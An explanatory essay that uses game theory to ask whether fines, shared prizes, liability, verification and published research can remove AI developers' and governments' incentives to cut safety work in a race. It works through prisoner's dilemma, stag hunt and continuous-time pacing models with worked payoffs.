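# Whether incentive design can remove the reasons to defect in AI development and deployment

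## What defection is, and what would count as removing the incentive for it

A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Many more organisations, the deployers, adapt those models or use them in products and services. Governments regulate both groups while competing with one another over the technology. Safety work takes time and money from all of these parties, because someone has to test a system before its release and sometimes delay the release or give up the project. Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied situations in which every member of a group can gain by skimping on something they all want. Here, their term "defect" means gaining speed, money or power for oneself by doing less for safety than the parties would jointly choose.

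*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says an AI company cooperates when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects when it lets that level drop. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else. The paper's argument assumes a first-mover advantage, which is the extra benefit of reaching a capability before rivals. This advantage can come from patents, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. The paper concedes that the advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since a latecomer can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market. Where the advantage is weak, companies gain less by cutting safety for speed.

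OpenAI is an example of what defection by a developer can look like. It promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very capable future systems in line with human intentions. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a Fortune report that it had broken the promise. Among deployers, a court system that buys software to estimate which defendants are risky to release before trial saves money if it skips the check for bias. As Askell and colleagues point out, the harm from a biased tool falls mostly on the accused and not on the buyer. For governments, the nearest case is a declared policy of racing. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. That is defection only if the United States and its rivals would all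 be better off going slower, which is contested.

Defendants have no say in which software a court buys, so any harm it does them is what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make the choice. A pact between vendors and courts would not help defendants if both parties are content with the tool as it is. Askell and colleagues therefore describe low safety as a collective action problem among companies only where it is also worse for the companies themselves. They add that some collective action problems benefit everyone else. In a price war, for example, each firm would prefer that all of them had kept prices high, but customers gain from the lower prices.

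### The two games

The best-known model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first ran an experiment with it in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the version below, the players are two developers, A and B. Each can test its next model fully (cooperate) or cut the tests and release early (defect). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

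| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both companies defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. That outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither company gains by changing its own choice alone. A company that switched to cooperating would fall from 1 to 0, whereas if both were cooperating, either could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

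Now exchange the 3 and the 5, so that joint cooperation pays better than defecting alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Neither choice is dominant, because each player does best by matching the other's choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation with 5 each and mutual defection with 1 each. Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, argue that the race itself has the stag hunt's payoffs when its outcomes are valued correctly.

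### Three results that look alike

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation call it a problem without a solution, because mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in it. A remedy therefore has to change the game, as a law, a contract or a treaty can. People who say that such a change has "fixed the incentives" may mean very different things.

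Removing the incentive to defect may mean making cooperation the dominant strategy, so that each party does best by cooperating whatever the others do. Each party can see this from its own payoffs alone and doesn't have to trust the others. Strictly speaking, this is the only case in which the incentive to defect is gone.

They may mean that cooperation has become one equilibrium among several, as in the stag hunt. A party that expects cooperation will now cooperate, but a party that expects defection will still defect, with good reason. Economists know this difficulty from mechanism design, which the Nobel Prize website's *Mechanism design theory* describes as the search for the best rules of the game for a given objective. Rules with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones. Finding rules under which every equilibrium is good is called the "implementation problem", and a passage in Marginal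 Revolution's *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007) credits economists of the late 1970s with showing that such rules exist in certain situations.

People who say that the incentive to defect has been removed may mean only that defection has become rarer. Suppose that ten companies would gain between $10 million and $100 million by skipping a test, in steps of $10 million, and that the law makes each expect to lose $65 million if it does. The six with the least to gain comply, and the four with the most to gain still skip the test. A compliance rate of 60 per cent may be a fine result for minor harms that add up, but it is a poor one where a single careless release can do most of the damage.

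### What a penalty or a shared prize does to the table

Small differences in who pays and who receives decide which of these results a scheme achieves. The table below applies five changes to the dilemma's payoffs. Each fine is the amount a defector expects to pay.

| Change | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Defection dominant |
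| Fine of 3 on a lone defector only | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Fine of 3 on every defector | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Cooperation dominant |
| Fine of 1.5 on every defector | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Bonus of 3 each if both cooperate | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Lone defector gives the other half of its 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |

If the parties police one another, a fine would probably fall only on a lone defector, because the party that kept the agreement punishes the one that broke it, and once both have broken it nobody is left to impose the fine. That produces a stag hunt. An outside authority that fines every defector the same amount makes cooperation the dominant strategy, but only if the fine is large enough. A fine of 1.5 instead produces a game of chicken, in which each company prefers to do the opposite of what the other does.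 The likely result is that one company cuts its tests and its rival does not.

The two prizes differ in the same way. A company that cooperates alone gets nothing from a bonus that depends on joint cooperation, so a company that doubts its rival still defects. Requiring the winner to share its winnings with the loser reduces both the gain from getting ahead and the loss from falling behind. With these numbers, an equal split removes the incentive to defect entirely, provided the winner actually pays.

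### When a sanction is large enough

Fines work only when somebody detects the offence. The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, takes the expected punishment to be, roughly, the probability of punishment times its size, so that a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction weighs as much as a certain loss of $100. He also gives his colleague Gary Becker's formula for what an offender can expect. Write G for the gain, F for the sanction and p for the probability of detection and conviction. An offender who cares only about average returns expects

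p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F.

Defection stops paying when this is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition:

p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before its tests are finished, and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding out. A $100 million fine would cost the company only $20 million on average, so the early release would still pay. To offset the gain, the fine would have to rise to $250 million, or the chance of detection to one in two.

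G also depends on what others do. In the dilemma above, defecting gains a company 2 when its rival cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 when its rival defects (1 instead of 0). The expected fine must exceed the larger gain to make cooperation dominant, so 3 sufficed in the table and 1.5 did not.

A very large fine (F) cannot make up for a very low chance of being caught (p), even though raising a fine costs less than hiring inspectors. Stigler explains why. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000, so sanctions have to rise with the size of the offence to deter the large ones. Courts also convict innocent parties, and the more often they do, the less anyone gains by obeying. Askell and colleagues add that an AI company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that.

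Inspectors are more likely to catch a company that offends repeatedly. If they catch one offence in five, they have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching a company at least once in ten offences. Stigler concludes that an offender does better with rare attempts at very large sums. A company that cuts corners once, on the model that puts it far ahead, fits this pattern, and its lead may matter more than the fine by the time a court reaches a verdict.

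### What makes cooperation likelier

Deterrence works on the defector's payoff. Askell and colleagues look at the whole table and name five factors that favour cooperation. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating, and let a, b, c and d be A's payoffs when both cooperate, when A alone cooperates, when A alone defects and when both defect. A does better to cooperate if

q × a + (1 − q) × b > q × c + (1 − q) × d.

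| Factor | Term | What favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q | More confidence that the other will cooperate |
| Shared upside | a | A larger gain when both cooperate |
| Low exposure | b | A smaller loss for a party that cooperates alone |
| Low advantage | c | A smaller gain for a party that defects alone |
| Shared downside | d | A worse result when both defect |

With the dilemma's numbers, the condition is 3q > 4q + 1, which no probability satisfies. Trust alone doesn't help there, because a company that is certain its rival will cooperate still does best by defecting. With the stag hunt's numbers, the condition is 5q > 2q + 1, so A cooperates if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is above 1/3. This threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 1/2 in the stag hunt created by fining lone defectors 3. It is 3/4 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hunting example,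 where a lone hunter is sure of a hare worth 3 and the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, so a hunter who knows nothing about his partner should go after the hare.

Existing institutions already affect these terms. Customers raise a and b by paying more for safe products, and lower c and d by paying less for unsafe ones. Regulation can forbid defection or put a price on it, and liability for harm lowers the expected value of getting ahead by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues fear that AI companies might race to the bottom, and they think these mechanisms explain why drug companies do not. One of their footnotes gives an important exception. If mutual defection becomes worse than cooperating alone, but defecting against a cooperator is still better than mutual cooperation, the game becomes chicken, and greater trust that B will cooperate gives A more reason to defect.

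The model admittedly simplifies a good deal. Real companies choose among many levels of safety spending, may defect unintentionally by misjudging a risk, and may not agree on what counts as a breach. They also interact repeatedly, and a company that expects later retaliation has less to gain from defecting.

### Questions for any scheme

An incentive scheme that changes only one party's payoffs can make that party cooperate but leave it exposed to rivals that defect. A fine on one company, for example, doesn't change a foreign rival's incentives. Askell and colleagues also warn that AI companies can relocate, so national rules may lead governments to compete to regulate less.

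Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which gives information about whether a party keeps its obligations, from enforcement, which changes the payoff for breaking them. The deterrence condition requires both, because a sanction deters no one if p, the probability of detection, is zero. However, an inspector who can verify compliance may also learn secrets that the inspected party wants to keep.

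Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, distinguish peers, who bear the cost of punishing a violator themselves, from institutions with a budget for the task. Peers might punish a careless developer by refusing to share research with it or by damaging its reputation among recruits. Institutions cost more to set up but can impose stronger incentives. Industry schemes may also work better when a public authority backs them. Observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations above the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest one reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

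*Why would the parties accept it?* Sovereign states can refuse inspection, and Han and colleagues cite climate, fisheries and timber agreements as evidence that compliance is hard to enforce on them. Companies can lobby or leave. Some of their employees support pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers. But employees do not decide what their employers sign. In Askell and colleagues' account, a company should pay for a cooperative scheme up to the extra value it expects from cooperation. A leader that expects to win anyway may see no such value, even if the parties as a group would gain. It then has a reason to join only if the others can compensate it from their gains.

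## One-shot models of the race and the levers they identify

The payoffs in the previous section's tables were assumptions. Several models of the AI race instead derive payoffs from conditions that governments or companies might be able to change, such as the number of competitors, the value of coming first and the added danger from rushing. In the simplest of these models, each party chooses once, before seeing what the others have done.

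### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

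Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

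Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 start at the same safety level s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2. The team stops lowering its safety level when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e). Here that is 1/2, so the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

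With n teams, the harm a team expects from its own carelessness falls to ε/n, because it suffers that harm only if it wins, and it now wins less often. Safety falls to µ/(n × e). Five teams would choose a safety level of 1/5 and face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Enmity instead raises the gain from carelessness, so the more a team minds losing, the more safety it will give up to avoid it.

These choices also depend on what teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows its own capability x, but not its rival's, sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this example, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake.

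Suppose the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. Teams that know neither capability both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Teams that know only their own capability choose 0.4 and 0.3, and the stronger one wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The stronger team wins in all three cases, so giving up precautions does not change who wins.

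The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

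Disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. With private knowledge, enmity of 0.5 and µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that takes risks.

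The model implies that policymakers can reduce the danger through mergers, shared technology and anything else that makes rivals mind losing less, and by steering research towards methods in which recklessness gains little. Secrecy about capabilities would usually help too, though Armstrong and colleagues admit that it can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The model doesn't cover inspections of whether a team keeps to a promised safety level, because these supply a different kind of information and teams in the model make no promises.

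### The point at which two countries both accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the older model leaves out why anyone invests in speed. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

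The country that develops the technology first receives A, and the other, which can still adopt it, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, less than 1/2. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), and it costs c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

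(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is the larger. Say that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, and the game changes when c passes 24.

| Cost of acceleration | Both cautious | Lone accelerator | Lone cautious country | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
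| c = 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 | Stag hunt |

No value of c makes caution the dominant choice. If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the other improves its odds by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium at every value of c. A larger c only reduces how confident a country must be that its rival will be cautious. With these payoffs and c above 24, caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds 24/c, which is 60 per cent when c is 40 and 10 per cent when c is 240.

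The condition also shows where a policy could act. Sharing the benefits of AGI raises B and narrows the gap between first and second. Anything that makes haste less effective raises x. Better evidence of danger raises the c that governments perceive, and liability could do the same for a company, which would otherwise ignore harm to others. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves.

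Governments can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with repeated rounds. Each round ends without AGI with probability p, and the countries then collect an interim return on the AI they already have. Write C for a country's interim return when both are cautious and F for its return when it alone accelerates. If neither country reacts to the other, mutual caution is stable only if

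((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F.

With c at 10 and p at 0.9, the left side is about 1.56, so a country would have to earn at least that much more per round by being cautious than by accelerating alone. This condition is hard to meet, since the faster developer would normally expect to have the better product to sell in the meantime.

Countries that react to each other have better prospects of staying cautious. Suppose both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and suppose for simplicity that interim returns are always the same. A defector then gets better odds for only one round, which is worth (1 − p) × 24, but guarantees that AGI will bring the loss of 10 when it arrives. Caution holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 10/24, or about 42 per cent, even though the one-shot game with the same numbers is a prisoner's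 dilemma. The threat to accelerate in response works only if the other country notices the defection, and it weakens as AGI gets close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which two firms can change speed at any moment, also finds that racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is intermediate.

The RAND model leaves out a good deal, as its authors acknowledge. It has only two players and assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. Latecomers may do better than pioneers, in which case B could exceed A. The model also combines the rewards of developing AGI with those of using it. The United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them through its economy, and a country that cares more about spreading them loses less by coming second.

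### More companies, less compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models how each firm splits a limited budget between speed and safety, which neither of the previous models explains. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

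Adding firms has two opposing effects on each firm's incentive to race. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) note that a firm with many rivals has fewer resources and can do less to improve its own chance of winning, which weakens its reason to race. But the danger of catastrophe depends on how the winning firm balanced speed against safety, so a firm's own haste hurts it only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals. This second effect only partly offsets the first. Even so, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

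In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a related model in which each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed stock. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

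| | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One common share for all, chosen for their joint benefit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not predict anything. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three developers would choose the 50 per cent share he had assumed. The more informative part is the rule behind the table. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

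N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three developers, the first part comes to 0.75 per cent, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second part, the contest for the prize, adds 7.5 per cent. Under a common rule the threshold is 0.25 per cent, because all the danger counts and no developer can get ahead.

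The contest for the prize and each developer's failure to count all the danger it creates multiply each other, so reducing either one helps a great deal. The share of the added risk attributed to the prize therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it after correcting the developers' failure closes only about 39 per cent.

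If the model instead assumes that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, each may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Competition can also delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that some firms wait too long to deploy AI because they would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run the risk themselves. Firms are more likely to deploy too early when an early release brings an advantage and when their technologies are alike.

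According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the working paper's three authors teach, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. The model's set-up suggests that this happens because a firm whose rival has slowed is more likely to win, and so more likely to suffer from its own haste. The commitment has to be credible, because a firm that could quietly speed up again would give its rivals no reason to slow down.

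Gan finds a weaker and less reliable response. In his model of N developers, when one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. With two developers, any prize is large enough for the rival to slow down. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Even when rivals slow down, they match only part of that restraint, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than the same limit imposed on everyone.

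Companies may race even when the winner can expect a net loss. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each company, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A company that loses the race, or never enters it, can expect −80, because the catastrophe would affect it too. Staying in the race is therefore the better choice unless leaving would make the others much safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which the industry is in this position. UChicago Harris suggests that this may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits ease the pressure to give up safety to keep up with rivals. But a company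 that expects to gain from winning could behave the same way, so this behaviour doesn't show whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

That question matters for limits on computing power. In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Above the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a limit would both delay AGI and make it safer. Below that number, more resources make AGI safer because firms can invest in safety as well as speed, so a limit would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. A regulator who has reduced the number of competitors might therefore do better to support those that remain, as Dziuda proposes.

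The government could fund its own project with public money. Adding a competitor would normally raise the risk, but UChicago Harris reports that a public project that puts safety before speed could make private companies more cautious. The argument is the same as for a credible commitment by a company, and it fails in the same way if the government starts to care about winning. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that countries have an extra motive to race, which is to stop a rival from getting there first.

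Gan also considers what would happen if developers published every advance in capability immediately. They would share one frontier, so none could get ahead. Because each developer's research would advance all of them, each would weigh the full danger against its own benefit and slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, because that knowledge only makes a lead feel less secure, whereas rivals can use published research, which removes the lead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some results, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

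A rule that does not restrict speed has a limited effect. In Gan's model, forcing three developers to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The developers respond to the safer conditions by racing harder, raising the share they devote to capability research to 75 per cent.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

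People who think a slowdown is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race, because a party could too easily break out and reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Hunter Ash argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

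The essay's reply rests on a small model. Two sides either build superintelligence or pause, and if both pause they get 0. Whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability q, and everyone then gets the doom payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − q) × W + q × D. Building alone is therefore better than pausing together only if

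q < W/(W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

| W = 1, D = −9 | Both pause | Lone builder | Lone pauser | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
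| q = 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |

The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does mean each side needs more confidence that the other will pause. In the second row, pausing is the better choice if the probability that the other side will pause is above 44 per cent. If losing were four times as bad as winning is good, the figure would be 67 per cent. The essay therefore holds that a treaty needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will pause, and that the hard part is verification.

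The conclusions of the RAND model and the essay both depend on how the harm a party expects if it alone races compares with what it gains by getting ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the race is a stag hunt by estimating the harm as higher and the gain as lower. They argue that racing adds more danger than its supporters allow, including nuclear instability and less effective safety research, and they doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely.

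Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which Abraham and colleagues cite as an analysis of when cooperation is stable, gives a reason for A and c to rise together. A government might race because it believes that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which makes A large. If its rivals believe this too, they have reason to treat its project as a mortal threat and to attack or sabotage it, which makes c large as well. In the earlier example, doubling A from 100 to 200 raises the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 54. A c of 40 would then be too small for a stag hunt, unless the added risk of war raised it by more than 14.

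The argument over "P(doom)", the overall chance of catastrophe, tends to hide a difference between the essay and the RAND model. In the essay, the alternative to racing is not to build at all, so a lone builder is responsible for the entire risk. In the RAND model, the cautious countries also build AGI, only more slowly, and c is the *extra* harm from haste. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent at any speed should think c is close to zero. For that person, a complete halt may be a stag hunt while a slowdown remains a prisoner's dilemma. A slowdown changes the game only if the parties believe the extra time will make AI safer.

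They also have to believe it at the same time. Suppose one country in the RAND example thinks c is 40 and the other thinks it is 10. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one knows this and accelerates too, since it prefers 20 to −4. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero. A leader who put the risk at 2 per cent would face a stag hunt only if he thought doom was more than 49 times as bad as winning is good.

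Readers of the essay questioned whether leaders weigh the outcomes like this. One pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see delay as a death sentence, which would make winning worth far more. The essay's author replied that few government leaders are thinking about life extension, though company heads may be. If the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, and the risk is very low, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. Racing would then not be defection, since neither side would be giving up anything they jointly want.

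The RAND model and the essay both assume that a second racer adds no danger of its own. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would like to relax, and the essay's author says in a reply to a reader that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. If a second accelerating country adds another 30 to the cost in the RAND example with c at 40, both countries get −10 when both accelerate, while a country that stays cautious against an accelerating rival still gets −4. Caution is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a fine or treaty.

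## A model of two firms that can slow down without a regulator

In most of the models so far, each party chooses once and cannot respond to its rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. It examines when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without being forced to.

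### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. At speed 1 it races and gains one unit of capability per period, and at speed 0 it pauses. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. The threshold represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, and neither firm can influence it.

The danger depends on the more capable of the two firms. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its probability per unit of time (the hazard) may grow with the distance above the threshold. If the firms pause when a system is already above the threshold, it stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

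Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, one more unit of capability raises a firm's profit by 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by 26 per cent. If both advance by one unit, both earn 22 per cent more. The model requires α to be larger than β, so progress by both firms always enlarges their profits, and development itself costs nothing.

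### The racing and pacing strategies

A firm with the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on the two firms' positions:

| Leading capability | Two level firms | Leader, if there is a gap | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Race | Races | Races |
| At the threshold | Advance at speed g | Advances at speed g if the gap is small enough, otherwise races | Races |
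| A little above it | Pause until safety catches up | Pauses, at once or after racing a little further, or races for ever | Races |
| Far above it | Race | Races | Races |

Under a pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level with the leader at the threshold, and then both firms keep to speed g. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, and the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that will soon catch up.

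### When one firm gains by breaking away

Suppose that both firms stand exactly at the threshold. If both pace for ever, no disaster can happen and profits grow at the rate g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, the future is worth

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

to each firm for every unit of profit it currently earns. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time. When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ0, racing is worth

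R(0) = 1/(r − α + β + λ0).

With r = 0.25, g = 0.5, and α and β as before, P(0) is 6.67. R(0) is 10 if the hazard is 0.05 and 5 if it is 0.15. The firms are better off racing together at the lower hazard and pacing together at the higher one.

This compares joint pacing only with joint racing, not with what one firm gets by changing its own speed. A leader at the threshold avoids the hazard λ0 by slowing from 1 to g, but the profit growth it gives up depends on the rival. If the rival slows too, the leader gives up (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 here. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α, or 0.25. These two amounts are the model's cutoffs.

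A firm that breaks away from joint pacing does not get ahead, because its rival sees the change and speeds up immediately. It can expect only R(0), so pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least 0.10. The racing strategy is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most 0.25. Above that, a leader would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. In the table below, the column for a lone leader gives the value of pacing forever with a lead so large that the rival never catches up.

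| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | 3.33 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | 3.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 6.67 | 2.86 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms prefer to race, so neither is defecting. Racing gives them a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten periods and makes one certain eventually, but they accept that risk for the sake of their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

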